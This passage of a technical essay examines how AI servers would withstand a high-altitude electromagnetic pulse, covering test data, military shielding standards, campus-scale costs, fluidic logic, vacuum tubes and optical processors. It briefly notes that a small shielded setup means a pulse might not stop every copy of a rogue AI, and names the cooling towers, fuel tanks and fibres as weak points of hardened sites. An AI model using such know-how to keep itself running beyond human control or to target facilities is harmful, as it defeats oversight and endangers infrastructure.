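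Experimenters usually test bare boards in full view of the source, but in a real attack the building and the computer's metal case would both weaken the field. The windowless, metal-sided building that Vermeer mentions provides 20 dB of shielding, which would reduce a 50 kV/m pulse to 5 kV/m. That is enough to damage electronics, according to Radasky and Savage's summary, but the Polish notebooks would probably keep working, since none of them failed at 10 kV/m. One can therefore use published data to predict either damage or normal operation in the same room.

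Differences in how quickly pulses rise add to the uncertainty. Radasky and Savage cite experiments on a computer motherboard in which faster pulses caused trouble at lower peak fields. Camp and Garbe's 1.5 to 3 kV/m came from a pulse that rose in 0.1 nanoseconds. The standard E1 pulse rises in 2.5 nanoseconds, so it might need a higher peak field to have the same effect on the same board.

Cables have the opposite effect. Camp and Garbe's machines had none outside the board, whereas a server has power leads and often copper network cables. A larger test chamber doesn't fully solve this. According to the IEC report, HEMP simulators produce the right field over a few metres to tens of metres, while a real HEMP is nearly uniform over tens of kilometres. No simulator can reproduce what a long power or telephone line would pick up. Engineers therefore also inject pulses directly into the wires,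 and Rooney and colleagues' relay results show how misleading it would be to do only one kind of test.

Orientation matters too, as the street lights in Hawaii showed. Turning a computer or moving a cable can change the voltage a lot, but trying every angle takes time and money. Radasky and Savage say that most experimenters have not done so thoroughly, and that most of the faults they saw would occur at weaker fields in the worst orientation. So tests on bare boards make computers look too fragile in some respects and too robust in others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

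### The missing tests of AI servers

None of these experiments included a graphics processor or a rack of AI servers, and public results for such equipment appear to be scarce. The newest computers in the table are the notebooks of 2015 and 2016. A test method already exists, since IEC (2001) published a standard for testing electronic equipment against both the fields of a HEMP and the surges it produces on cables.

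There may be little demand for test results. Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* reports that many operators have left EMP out of their risk assessments and taken no protective measures. Przesmycki and Wnuk write that manufacturers are reluctant to let anyone publish how susceptible their systems are.

Predicting how an AI server would respond to a pulse from tests on a desktop PC would be little better than guesswork. The server has a metal chassis and usually sits in a metal rack, which should help protect it. Its chips have much smaller transistors than a Pentium III, and it draws far more power through heavier cables, and these differences may not help. Servers also work in groups, so if one switch or power controller malfunctions, a job spread over many processors may stop even though nearly all of them are unharmed.

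A useful test would use a working server rack with its normal power supply, network cables and cooling controls. Engineers would expose the rack to the pulse from several directions, inject surges into its cables in separate tests, and record temporary upsets separately from permanent damage.

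## Ordinary computers inside a shielded building

Nobody appears to have published the field strength at which a rack of AI servers fails, but an operator with a good enough metal enclosure may not need to know it. The pulse inside would be far weaker than any field that has upset a computer in published tests. The US military protects important communications and computer sites in this way. Its rulebook for permanent buildings is the Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), better known as MIL-STD-188-125-1. (C4I stands for command, control, communications, computer and intelligence.)

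The standard is meant for sites where even a brief upset could be disastrous, such as those that warn of a nuclear attack. Nearly all the essential equipment goes inside a closed metal barrier that protects it, so the equipment itself can be ordinary. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities* (2021) lists a newer revision, but its distribution seems to be restricted, so outsiders have to work from the 1998 text.

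### The metal barrier

The barrier is a continuous conducting box that includes the floor and ceiling. *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from the US Department of Homeland Security's National Coordinating Center for Communications, recommends welded steel sheets 3 to 6 mm thick.

Even the thinner sheet is more than thick enough to block most of the pulse. A rapidly changing current stays near the surface of a metal, weakening by 8.7 dB with each "skin depth" it penetrates. At 1 MHz, the skin depth of steel is about 0.2 mm if we ignore the steel's magnetism, which makes it smaller. A 3 mm sheet is therefore at least 15 skin depths thick and weakens the wave by about 130 dB. Skin depth grows as the frequency falls, and the guidelines recommend steel over copper partly because steel shields better at low frequencies.

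Most of the leakage therefore comes through seams, doors, pipes and wires. The Department of Defense wants as few openings as possible. Its design aims include fewer than 20 pipes, fewer than 10 ventilation openings and no more than two commercial power feeders. Pipes and long cables should all enter at one place, as far as possible from the doors and vents.

### Optical fibre, air and people

A hollow metal pipe carries radio waves only above a certain frequency, called its cutoff. Below the cutoff the wave is too long to fit across the pipe and dies away inside it. The National Coordinating Center for Communications gives this estimate:

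cutoff frequency ≈ 150,000,000 ÷ d

The frequency is in hertz and d is the pipe's width in metres. The formula is exact for a rectangular pipe. For a round pipe, the constant is about 176 million, so the formula gives a conservative estimate.

How fast the wave dies away follows from the theory of waveguides. Well below the cutoff of a round pipe, the field shrinks by a factor of about 40 over each diameter of length, which gives:

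attenuation ≈ 32 dB × length ÷ diameter

Suppose an optical fibre enters through a pipe 1 cm wide and 5 cm long. The estimated cutoff is 15 GHz, far above the frequencies that matter in a HEMP. The pipe is five diameters long, so it weakens the field by about 160 dB, or a factor of 100 million. The light in the fibre passes through because its frequency is more than ten thousand times the cutoff.

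The Department of Defense requires a cutoff of at least 1.5 GHz and at least 80 dB of attenuation at 1 GHz. By the estimate above, the pipe can be up to 10 cm wide.

The fibre cable must contain no metal. Manufacturers sometimes add metal to strengthen a cable or carry power, but a wire through the pipe would turn it into a coaxial line, which has no cutoff frequency, so the pulse would travel into the building. For the same reason, builders must fill the pipe or cap its ends so that nobody later pushes a wire through it. The electronics outside that turn electrical signals into light are still exposed and need their own protection if the site depends on them.

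Air enters through honeycomb panels, in which each cell is a narrow metal pipe. People enter through two shielded doors, with an interlock that keeps at least one shut except in an emergency. A metal corridor that acts as a waveguide may connect the doors, but it must be at least five times as long as the diagonal of its cross-section. A corridor 1 m wide and 2.1 m high would have to be nearly 12 m long. Its cutoff would be only about 70 MHz, so the doors would have to stop the higher frequencies.

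### Filters and surge arresters

A power line can't be replaced with glass fiber, but a surge arrester and a low-pass filter can protect it. The arrester hardly conducts at the line's normal voltage, but above a threshold it diverts current to the ground. The filter lets the 50 or 60 Hz supply through and blocks rapid changes, which helps because the arrester takes time to respond. According to the National Coordinating Center for Communications, a pulse as fast as E1 can push up to three times an arrester's rated voltage past it, and a filter behind the arrester is the best way to remove this excess.

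Luzetsky (2025) writes in *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure* that ordinary surge protectors cannot react quickly enough to E1. The federal guidelines, however, estimate that a protector that limits a 120-volt supply to 240 volts would let through 720 volts, tripling the limit to allow for the fast pulse. Commercial equipment normally passes a test with fast pulses of 1,000 volts on its power lead, so a cheap protector might save an office computer, though a military site needs much more certainty.

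To test the protection on a commercial power line, engineers inject three pulses into each wire. They correspond roughly to E1, E2 and E3.

| Test pulse | Peak current | Width | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2,500 A | About half a microsecond | No more than 10 A gets through; no damage |
| Intermediate | 250 A | 3–5 milliseconds | No damage or loss of performance |
| Long | 1,000 A | 20–25 seconds | No damage or loss of performance |

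The short pulse must shrink by a factor of 250. The limit for copper data lines is much stricter, at 0.1 A, which is one reason the standard requires fibre wherever practical.

A motor-generator carries power through the barrier without a wire. The grid drives a motor outside, and a non-conducting shaft passes through a metal pipe in the barrier to turn a generator inside. The motor and its controls still need protection because they are outside the barrier.

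### Testing the shield and keeping it intact

Before the government accepts the building, engineers place a transmitting antenna on one side of the wall and a receiving antenna on the other, and compare the signal with one measured at the same distance without a wall. They divide the whole surface into sections no larger than 3.05 m by 3.05 m and test each at 380 or more frequencies from 10 kHz to 1 GHz, with the antennas in two orientations. A building 100 m long, 50 m wide and 10 m high has about 8,000 square metres of walls and roof, which requires at least 860 sections and 650,000 readings, plus extra tests at doors, vents and pipes. Automatic equipment steps through the frequencies, but people still have to move the antennas.

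A section can pass with a few weak readings, as long as no three neighbouring frequencies fall short and no more than 10% of the frequencies in any tenfold range do. Once the computers are installed and running, the engineers expose the building to radio waves and inject pulses into its wires to see whether the computers keep working, which they cannot tell from shielding measurements alone.

The shield can deteriorate without anyone noticing. Steel corrodes, or a contractor may run a new cable through the wall, and the computers work just as well in a leaky enclosure until a pulse arrives. The Department of Defense therefore requires a built-in system to monitor leaks, regular inspections, and a full retest at least every seven years. Whoever cuts or repairs the barrier must have that area tested again.

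AI operators often replace their hardware, which should cause little trouble because the barrier protects whatever is inside. But if the new servers need more power or cooling than the old ones, the operator may have to cut new openings in the barrier and repeat the tests.

### The field left inside

The National Coordinating Center for Communications gives rules of thumb for ordinary buildings. It follows the military standard for its strictest level of protection, and summarises that standard's requirement as "generally 80 dB up to 1 GHz". The table applies these figures to the IEC's 50,000 V/m pulse.

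| Building | Shielding | Field inside |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 dB | 50,000 V/m |
| Masonry | 5 dB | 28,000 V/m |
| Concrete, no windows | 10 dB | 16,000 V/m |
| Metal siding, no windows | 20 dB | 5,000 V/m |
| All metal, no windows | 30 dB | 1,600 V/m |
| Military barrier | 80 dB | 5 V/m |

Metal siding lets through a field strong enough to damage some electronics. An all-metal building lets through a field near the bottom of the range in which the bare PCs that Camp and Garbe tested began to malfunction. The military barrier lets through only a sixth of the lowest failure level in Radasky and Savage's review, which is about 30 V/m for a steady signal at one frequency.

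The military barrier would also greatly reduce the voltage that cables inside pick up. A metre of wire parallel to the electric field would pick up roughly 5,000 volts behind metal siding and 5 volts behind the military barrier. Commercial equipment normally tolerates fast pulses of 500 volts on its data cables.

The 5 V/m figure is only an estimate, because the standard's requirements vary with frequency and the pulse contains many frequencies. The actual pulse may also be stronger. The guidelines cite a report of Russian claims that special weapons could produce 200,000 V/m, which would leave 20 V/m inside, still below 30 V/m but not by much.

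The margin against IEMI is less certain. The standard's tests stop at 1 GHz, but experimenters have found computers vulnerable up to about 3 GHz. The National Coordinating Center for Communications therefore recommends 80 dB of shielding up to 10 GHz, which it says manufacturers of shielded rooms can already achieve. That would require ventilation panels with cells about 1 cm wide rather than 10 cm.

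### What it costs, and who has done it

The same guidelines put the cost of the strictest protection at 1% to 5% of the total cost of a new system if designers plan for it from the start. According to the guidelines, a 30 dB shield can cost far less than 1% at many sites.

Retrofitting is much more expensive. CISA's *Resilient Power Best Practices for Critical Facilities and Sites* (2022), a guide from the US government's infrastructure security agency, quotes the engineer George Baker as saying that military experience shows protection is ten times cheaper when it is designed in. Multiplying the 1% to 5% by ten would put retrofitting at 10% to 50%, although the two figures may not describe the same kind of project. Baker led the programme that developed the military standard and was a principal author of the 2019 guidelines, so both estimates come largely from the same expert.

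CISA is also less enthusiastic about shielding than the earlier guidelines. It says that adding a shielded room or building isn't currently cost-effective for most sites below CISA's highest resilience level. It recommends cheaper measures first, such as better surge protectors, buried cables and metal-free fibre. It also says that keeping spare equipment can cost much less than hardening. Spares would suit an AI operator that could accept an outage lasting days.

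None of these estimates is specific to AI. The price of the steel depends mainly on the size of the building, while the price of filters, generators and cooling equipment depends on how much power the building uses. AI chips are expensive for the space they occupy, so the steel might be a smaller share of the total than at a military site, and the electrical work a larger one.

The military standard names data processing centres among the sites it covers, so hardened computer rooms are not a new idea. Some companies advertise pulse-protected data centres, but a customer would need recent test reports to judge how well the protection works. Test reports on military sites may be classified. According to the standard, no commercial rules require this degree of hardening.

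### A campus that draws 300 megawatts

Large AI campuses draw hundreds of megawatts. Suppose one draws 300 MW and divides it equally among ten shielded buildings. Each building must bring in 30 MW of electricity and get rid of 30 MW of heat.

If the electricity arrives at 34,500 volts, each of the three wires in the supply carries about 500 A. Two feeders could easily carry that, but the filters would have to withstand the full voltage. If the operator lowers the voltage to 480 volts before filtering, the current rises to about 36,000 A per wire. With filters that carry 1,000 A each, one building would need more than 100 filters and the campus more than 1,000, all of which would need testing and maintenance.

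Cooling is difficult too. To remove 30 MW with air that warms by 10°C, fans would have to move about 2,500 cubic metres a second. At 2.5 metres a second, the air would need about 1,000 square metres of honeycomb panel. Water is far more practical. With the same temperature rise, about 720 litres a second would be enough, and two pipes, each some 70 cm across, could carry it in and out.

These pipes are much wider than the 10 cm limit, and water lowers a pipe's cutoff frequency about ninefold. The Department of Defense allows two solutions. Builders can divide the pipe into narrow channels, which for water would have to be about 1 cm wide, or they can continue the metal pipe inside the building as a second barrier. Both seem feasible, but narrow channels would resist the flow and might clog.

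The computers' heat must still leave the building, so cooling towers have to sit outside the shield. The standard treats such equipment as a special case, with protection for each part and its cables, and suggests moving delicate circuits indoors. This would be a large job on an AI campus, since every pump and fan outside might have a vulnerable controller.

The standard also requires a site to generate enough power to do its work without the grid, and the 2019 guidelines recommend more than 30 days of fuel. At 300 MW, the campus would use 216 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the campus would have to store 54 million litres, enough to fill about 1,800 large road tankers. Natural gas would avoid the storage, but only while the pipeline kept working, and some pipelines rely on electric compressors.

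The generators also need protection. CISA reports that some portable diesel generators had no problems in government pulse tests, but those generators had no cables attached. Other tests show that E1 can damage the electronic controls of some unprotected generators. The switch that starts a generator automatically when the grid fails can be another weak point, because it connects the controls to a long outside power line.

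An operator could shield only the most important machines instead of the whole building. Shielded racks joined by optical fibre are an accepted way to do this, and *Nuclear Environments and Effects Standards* (Scott and Rooney, 2018) lists an appendix on small shielded enclosures among the changes to the military standard. But every rack would need its own openings for power and cooling, so this makes more sense for a few racks than for thousands.

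Protection is much easier at the smallest scale. The yardstick model fits on one graphics card, and a computer that runs it might draw 1 kW. Running it for thirty days would take 180 litres of diesel, which fits in a single drum. Shielding an entire AI campus would be a major engineering project, but a shielded cabinet and a small protected generator could keep a modest language model running after a pulse. This would help a hospital that depends on such a model, but it also means that a HEMP might not stop every copy of a rogue AI.

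### What gets past a shield

A shield protects only against fields from outside. If someone carried a source of strong interference through the door, the metal walls would reflect some of its energy back into the room, where the computers may be ordinary commercial models with no special resistance. Guards and searches at the entrance would therefore be as important as the shielding.

Physical attackers would not need to breach the steel, because the cooling towers, fuel tanks and incoming fibres are easier targets than the computers.

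A hardened site may also survive a pulse that disables the outside systems it depends on. The standard relies on others to provide communication links that survive the pulse. If those links or the users' own equipment fail, users might be unable to reach an AI service that is still running. The 2019 guidelines recommend storing 30 days of food, water and spare parts along with the fuel. After that, the site would need deliveries from an economy that might still be without electricity.

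## Fluidic logic and vacuum electronics

A shielded building protects ordinary computers by keeping the electromagnetic pulse out. Fluidic logic circuits, which some engineers built in the 1960s, run on jets of air or liquid and have no electric currents for a pulse to disturb. They worked well in simple controllers but were far too slow and bulky for large computers. Vacuum tubes also have a reputation for surviving a pulse, although they are electronic and still need wires.

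### A switch made of air

Scientists at the US Army's Harry Diamond Laboratories discovered the fluid amplifier in 1959. They made it public on 2 March 1960, as their technical director recalled at the opening of the *HDL Fluidics State-of-the-Art Symposium* in 1974. Earlier hydraulic and pneumatic controls relied on pistons and valves, but in the new device only the fluid moved. *Fluerics 1. Basic Principles* (Kirshner, 1968) describes several kinds of fluid amplifier, of which the wall-attachment type suits digital computing because it can store a bit.

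The gate is a flat plate with a pattern of channels in it and a cover on each side. Air enters through a nozzle and forms a jet, which crosses a small chamber towards two output channels. The jet drags surrounding air along with it. Where a wall stands close to the jet, fresh air can't easily replace what the jet carries away, so the pressure on that side falls. The jet bends towards the wall until it attaches, which is called the Coanda effect. It then leaves through the output on that side.

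A small control nozzle opens into the chamber beside each wall. To switch the gate, a control jet blows air into the low-pressure pocket between the main jet and the wall. The rising pressure detaches the main jet, which swings to the other wall and flows to the other output. It stays there after the control jet stops, so the gate stores a bit.

The control jet also pushes the main jet directly. Univac engineers writing in Computer Design (1965) give the angle for two jets that meet at right angles:

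tan θ = M₂ ÷ M₁

M₂ is the momentum the control jet delivers each second, and M₁ is the same quantity for the main jet. A control jet with a fifth of the main jet's momentum turns the main jet by about 11 degrees, so a weak signal can redirect a stronger flow.

To make a NOR gate, the designer first makes the chamber lopsided, so that the main jet leaves on the right only while a control jet pushes it there, and otherwise leaves on the left. The designer then joins two input channels, A and B, to the same control nozzle. Air from either input pushes the jet to the right, so air comes out on the left only when A and B are both off.

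NOR gates alone are enough to build any digital circuit. A NOR gate that receives the same signal A at both inputs outputs NOT A. Applying NOR to NOT A and NOT B gives A AND B. Two NOR gates, each with its output connected to an input of the other, hold one bit of memory.

### FLODAC

*FLODAC* (1964), by Gluskin, Jacoby and Reader, describes a complete computer that Univac, a division of Sperry Rand, built from such gates. According to their later article in Computer Design, it needed 250 NOR elements and had 280, including spares. The elements were moulded plastic, joined by plastic tubes. An operator entered data by placing a finger over a hole, and coloured balls rose in glass tubes to show the result. The machine was working reliably within a few weeks of the start of construction.

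FLODAC's memory held only four words of four bits each, and the machine had four instructions: add, transfer, conditional jump and halt. Its clock ran at ten cycles a second and each instruction took four cycles, so it carried out 2.5 instructions a second.

The yardstick model needs about 16 billion operations for one token. If each operation took FLODAC a single instruction, the time would be:

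16,000,000,000 ÷ 2.5 = 6.4 billion seconds, or about 200 years

Univac's sources give two other clock speeds. Gehring, Jacoby and Reader's patent on the design, *Pure fluid computer*, gives four cycles a second as typical. Simpler circuits made from the same elements, packed closely together, reached 250 cycles a second.

| Clock | Instructions a second | Time for one token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cycles a second | 1 | 500 years |
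| 10 cycles a second | 2.5 | 200 years |
| 250 cycles a second | 62.5 | 8 years |

At the patent's speed, FLODAC would calculate no faster than a clerk with an abacus. Even these time estimates are much too low, because FLODAC had no multiply instruction and its words could hold only numbers from 0 to 15. Its entire 16-bit memory could hold only one of the model's 8 billion parameters, leaving no room for a program.

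In a brief on Sperry Rand's 1964 research, NASA suggested that thousands of miniature fluid elements might one day work together as "neurons", a step towards "high-order artificial intelligence". *Fluidics* (Joyce, 1983), a Harry Diamond report on the technology's uses, listed no neural networks among them.

### Size, power and the speed of sound

The Univac engineers hoped to make up for slow gates by using many cheap ones in parallel. FLODAC used two NOR elements to hold each bit and a third to read it, so storing the yardstick model's 128 billion bits the same way would take 384 billion elements. If each took up one cubic centimetre, they would fill a cube about 73 metres wide.

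A signal in air travels at roughly the speed of sound, about 340 metres a second, and would take a fifth of a second to cross that cube. An electrical signal is nearly a million times faster. FLODAC's long tubes delayed its signals and could also reflect them, so the engineers chose a slow clock of ten cycles a second to avoid these problems.

Power would be an even greater obstacle. The patent describes a supply nozzle about 0.5 mm wide and 3 mm deep, with air at a pressure of 20 inches of water, or 5,000 pascals. In an ideal nozzle, the air would flow at about 90 metres a second, and driving it would take 0.7 watts. At that rate, 384 billion elements would use 270 gigawatts, or 900 times as much as a 300-megawatt AI campus. Joyce reports that later elements with smoother flow could cut the power by a factor of ten or more, but the machine could still need as much as 27 gigawatts. Because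 the weights don't change while the model runs, a designer could save most of this power by storing them as holes in plastic sheets, but the machine would still have to read all the holes for every token.

Smaller gates would be faster and use less air, but viscosity limits how far they can shrink. Engineers compare a jet's momentum with the drag of viscosity by means of the Reynolds number:

Re = density × speed × width ÷ viscosity

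The Reynolds number for the patent's nozzle is about 3,000. For a nozzle 5 micrometres wide, with air at the same speed, it would be about 30, and viscosity would slow and spread the jet before it had gone far. Faster air would help only a little, since the jet already moves at about a quarter of the speed of sound. Yet 5 micrometres is about a thousand times the thickness of the thinnest layers in a modern transistor.

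### Fluidics and the pulse

The Univac engineers claimed that fluid devices neither emit radiation nor are harmed by it, and Joyce credits fluidics with "superior tolerance" to nuclear and electromagnetic radiation. Neither cites a test, but the claim is easy to believe for an electromagnetic pulse. A plastic gate has no conductor to pick up a voltage, and the pulse could not noticeably heat the plastic or make a spark in the air. Even in a metal gate, an induced current would have almost no effect on the fluid jet.

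The equipment around fluidic gates can still depend on electricity. Gehring and colleagues suggest an air compressor as the supply, and if an electric motor drives it, a grid failure would stop the computer. Joyce describes a military sensing circuit with fluidic amplifiers between an electric pump and an electronic control unit. Designers can avoid this dependence in some places. For example, the fluidic controls of the DC-10 airliner's thrust reversers, which help it slow down after landing, ran on air from the engines.

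By 1983 manufacturers had sold more than 100,000 fluidic controllers for air conditioning, and the same principle worked in lawn sprinklers and windscreen washers. The DC-10's fluidically controlled thrust-reverser system ran for an average of 9,510 hours between unscheduled removals, against about 4,000 on two other airliners with conventional pneumatic controls, though the aircraft also differed in other ways. Dirt is the main threat to a fluidic device. A fluidic valve that a paper mill installed in 1964 to control the level in a tank was still working when Joyce wrote, and had needed only occasional cleaning.

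A valve like that could be more useful to AI than a fluidic computer. After a pulse, fluidic controls might keep the water at the right level in the cooling towers outside a shielded building, although the pumps would still need power.

### Vacuum tubes

In a vacuum tube, a hot electrode called the cathode releases electrons, which cross an empty space to a positively charged plate. The voltage on a metal grid between the cathode and the plate controls how many electrons get through. A tube can therefore amplify a signal or act as a switch, like a transistor.

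A vacuum tube can survive a larger surge than a chip because of its size and materials. Suppose a wire picks up 500 volts from an E1 pulse. That is 500 times the normal voltage of a one-volt chip, and it may fall across an insulating layer a few nanometres thick. It is only twice the normal voltage of a 250-volt tube, where it typically falls across a gap of a tenth of a millimetre or more. If the current does jump the gap, it hits metal parts large enough to absorb the heat of a very short pulse.

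This protects the tube from damage better than it protects the circuit from upset. A few volts on the grid can change a tube's output, so 500 volts would swamp the signal for a moment. The circuit also contains transformers, capacitors and cables that may fail before the tube does. In 1962 the Starfish Prime test damaged a radio transmitter in Hawaii, where most electronic equipment still used tubes.

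Vacuum tubes would use far too much power to run a language model. A common type of double tube could store one bit but used about two watts just to heat its cathodes. Storing the yardstick model's weights in these tubes would take roughly 256 gigawatts, about as much as storing them in FLODAC's air gates.

### The tubes in the MiG-25

In 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 fighter to Japan, and Western experts found vacuum tubes in its electronics. According to a popular story, the designers chose tubes because they could survive the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. MiGFlug's *The Pilot Who Stole the Foxbat*, for example, says the tubes were not, or not entirely, "a sign of backwardness", because they were inherently hardened against a pulse.

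The radar did use vacuum tubes, but the evidence that they were chosen to survive nuclear war is weak. According to Microwave Journal, the radar was a much-modernised member of a family that dated back to 1956, so its designers may have continued with a technology they knew. They also wanted a very powerful radar. HistoryNet, which calls the tubes "delicate", explains that the radar had to burn through the jamming of enemy bombers. Tubes handle high power well, and a trade journal ran an item titled *Vacuum tubes still rule the roost in high-performance radar* (2008). The use of tubes in a radar is therefore not enough to show that it was designed for nuclear war.

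American specialists examined the aircraft, and Chevalier reported on it to the US Defense Intelligence Agency that September in *The MiG-25 Foxbat* (1976). But an inspection can show only which parts an aircraft contains, not why its designers chose them. Soviet design papers could settle the question. Until some turn up, it is safer to say that the tubes may have helped the radar survive a pulse than that the designers used them for that purpose.

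### Transistors with an empty channel

A team at NASA's Ames Research Center has tried to combine the vacuum tube with the microchip. In an ordinary transistor, current flows through a semiconductor channel. NASA describes a "vacuum-channel" transistor in which electrons instead cross a tiny empty gap, where no crystal lattice scatters them. Manufacturers could make it from familiar materials such as silicon. In *Nanoscale vacuum channel transistors fabricated on silicon carbide wafers*, Han and colleagues (2019) report making the devices on whole wafers, as chip factories do.

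The published speed estimates are promising. In a review of the field, Wang (2023) lists an estimated upper frequency of 460 GHz for a 2012 NASA device and an operating voltage below 5 volts for one from 2017. He also warns that challenges remain. When *Study introduces new nanoscale vacuum channel transistors* (2019) appeared, the NASA team was still planning to build circuits from its transistors, so a processor that could run a neural network was a long way off.

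Han and colleagues describe vacuum devices as stable under radiation and at high temperatures, but neither property shows that they would survive a pulse. A voltage on a gate still switches the device, and Tech Briefs reports that NASA reduced that voltage to 2 volts. This suits a low-power chip but removes much of the old tube's advantage, since a 500-volt surge would be 250 times the normal voltage. The gap is also very narrow, and some designs still have a solid insulating layer around the gate that a surge could puncture. The chip would also need metal wiring and a circuit board, which would collect voltage as they do in any other computer.

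### Radiation hardness and pulse hardness

Much of the confusion about these technologies comes from the word "radiation", which covers both radio waves and the ionising radiation from nuclear reactions or space, though the two harm electronics in different ways. Ionising radiation, such as gamma rays and fast particles, knocks electrons loose inside a chip. Some of the charge can become trapped in insulating layers and gradually change how the transistors switch. Fast particles can also knock atoms out of place in the crystal. An electromagnetic pulse harms a chip mainly through the voltages it induces in the surrounding wiring, and does not trap charge or displace atoms in this way.

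Protection against an electromagnetic pulse may therefore do little against ionising radiation, and vice versa. A 3 mm sheet of steel protects an ordinary server well from a pulse, since it blocks a 1 MHz radio wave almost completely, but about seven-eighths of gamma rays with an energy of one million electronvolts would pass straight through it. A satellite's processor may tolerate years of radiation in orbit, yet a surge from an unprotected cable could destroy it on the ground. Plastic fluidic gates may likewise survive a pulse but be damaged by heavy doses of ionising radiation, which make many plastics brittle, so the Univac engineers proposed metal gates for places with intense radiation.

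The gamma rays from a high-altitude nuclear explosion do not reach the ground, so a data centre below would only have to withstand the electromagnetic pulse. Its operator could infer almost nothing about whether the servers would keep working from a manufacturer's claim that a chip is "radiation-hardened".

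## Optical processors that run neural networks

Fluidic gates have no wires for a pulse to act on, but they are much too slow for AI. Light could offer the same protection at far higher speed, and optical processors have already run real neural networks. The best known is from Lightmatter, an American company that published its results in *Nature* in April 2025. Later that year, *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) described a very different machine built at Microsoft. Both machines surround their optics with electronics, which would probably determine how well they survived a pulse.

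### How an interferometer multiplies

Two light waves that meet in step reinforce each other, and two that meet out of step cancel. A Mach-Zehnder interferometer uses this effect to multiply. It splits a beam equally between two paths, delays the light in one of them, and recombines the paths in front of two exits. If φ is the delay as an angle, with 360° for one full wavelength, the exits receive these fractions of the light:

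plus exit = cos²(φ ÷ 2)

minus exit = sin²(φ ÷ 2)

A photodetector at each exit turns the light into an electric current, and a circuit subtracts the minus current from the plus current. The difference between the two fractions is cos φ, so the result is the brightness of the input multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1, which the delay sets.

In the earlier example, inputs 3 and 4 with weights 2 and −1 should give 2. A weight of 2 is too large for the interferometer, so the computer halves both weights first and doubles the answer at the end.

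| Input | Halved weight | Delay | Light at plus exit | Light at minus exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0° | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 120° | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | | 4 | 3 |

The totals differ by 1, and doubling that difference gives 2. The addition needs no extra parts, because a detector that receives two beams measures their combined power. The beams must have different wavelengths, or they would interfere with each other.

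A layer of a neural network does many of these sums at once. With 128 inputs and 128 outputs, it has 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights, and a mesh of interferometers needs roughly one adjustable delay for each. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, calculate how much light such a mesh loses. A beam may have to cross 129 splitters, losing 0.23 dB at each, or about 30 dB in total. This leaves about a thousandth of the light, even before the mesh divides it among the outputs. A mesh twice as wide would let through about a millionth, which is one reason optical cores are small.

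### One calculation in Lightmatter's design

Lightmatter's package contains six chips: four optical cores, each handling a 128 × 128 matrix, and two digital control chips. *Photonic Accelerators for Image Segmentation in Autonomous Driving and Defect Detection* (Nair, Widemann and colleagues, 2023) describes how an earlier Lightmatter design carries out a calculation. The team simulated the design on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs).

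1. Electronic memory supplies the weights and inputs. Digital circuits cut the weight matrix into tiles that fit the core and divide each row of a tile by its largest weight. In a row whose largest weight is 0.6, a weight of 0.25 becomes 0.417.
2. A digital-to-analog converter turns each number into a voltage. The weights have 7 bits, which allow 127 values from −63/63 to 63/63. The closest to 0.417 is 26/63, which corresponds to an original weight of 0.248, so rounding has already caused an error of about 1%. The inputs have 10 bits.
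3. The input voltages drive modulators, which set the brightness of the light. The weight voltages set the delays in the interferometers.
4. The light crosses the interferometers, and photodetectors turn it into electric currents.
5. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and an 11-bit analog-to-digital converter measures it.
6. Digital circuits undo the scaling, add up the results from different tiles and apply the network's nonlinear function.

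Without the nonlinear function, a network with many layers could do no more than a network with one, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. This function is hard to perform with light because beams normally pass through one another unchanged.

The amplifier makes up for some of the converter's limited precision. A sum of 128 products of 7-bit and 10-bit numbers can take about 8 million values, but an 11-bit converter can distinguish only about 2,000. Amplifying the signal fourfold lets the converter register differences a quarter as large. But the converter can then no longer measure sums above a quarter of the maximum, so the method works well only if such sums are rare.

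The remaining errors affect some networks more than others. In the simulation, a large image model called Swin-large kept 99.9% of its normal accuracy on street scenes. An older design, ResNet50, fell to 80% of its normal accuracy, then recovered to 99.5% after further training with simulated noise.

### What Lightmatter's processor has run

According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the 2025 processor uses the same kind of scaling and amplification. Published accounts disagree about whether it multiplies with light or with electronics. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review of the field, describes the cores as networks of interferometers. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, several of whom work at IBM, write that light only distributes the inputs, while electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the products. Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher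 at the University of Jena who was not involved, says in heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* that Lightmatter has not disclosed enough for a conclusive evaluation.

Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second. It uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, so light accounts for about 2% of the total. The package has 50 billion transistors, and some of its circuits only stabilise the optical parts, which drift with temperature. Lightmatter says that each of the roughly one million optical components is stabilised this way.

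At the published speed of 65.5 trillion operations per second and power of 78 watts, the processor performs 0.84 trillion operations per joule. Lightmatter advertises about 300 times as much, 262 trillion operations per watt, in *Building What Comes Next*, a page about its plans. If the published speed and power are correct, the advertised figure can't describe the whole processor.

Lightmatter ran several well-known networks on its processor, including ResNet, which recognises images, BERT, which analyses text, a program that plays Atari games, and a small text generator trained on Shakespeare. The review lists an accuracy of 86.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and 83.2% at judging whether film reviews were favourable. heise online reports that the processor reached 90% of a conventional processor's accuracy in classifying images, but just under 30% in answering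 questions in ordinary language. Lightmatter's claim that accuracies approach those of 32-bit electronics without retraining therefore holds for some tasks but fails badly for at least one.

These networks are tiny by current standards. BERT-tiny, the version of BERT in the review, has about 4.4 million parameters. The yardstick model is about 1,800 times as large.

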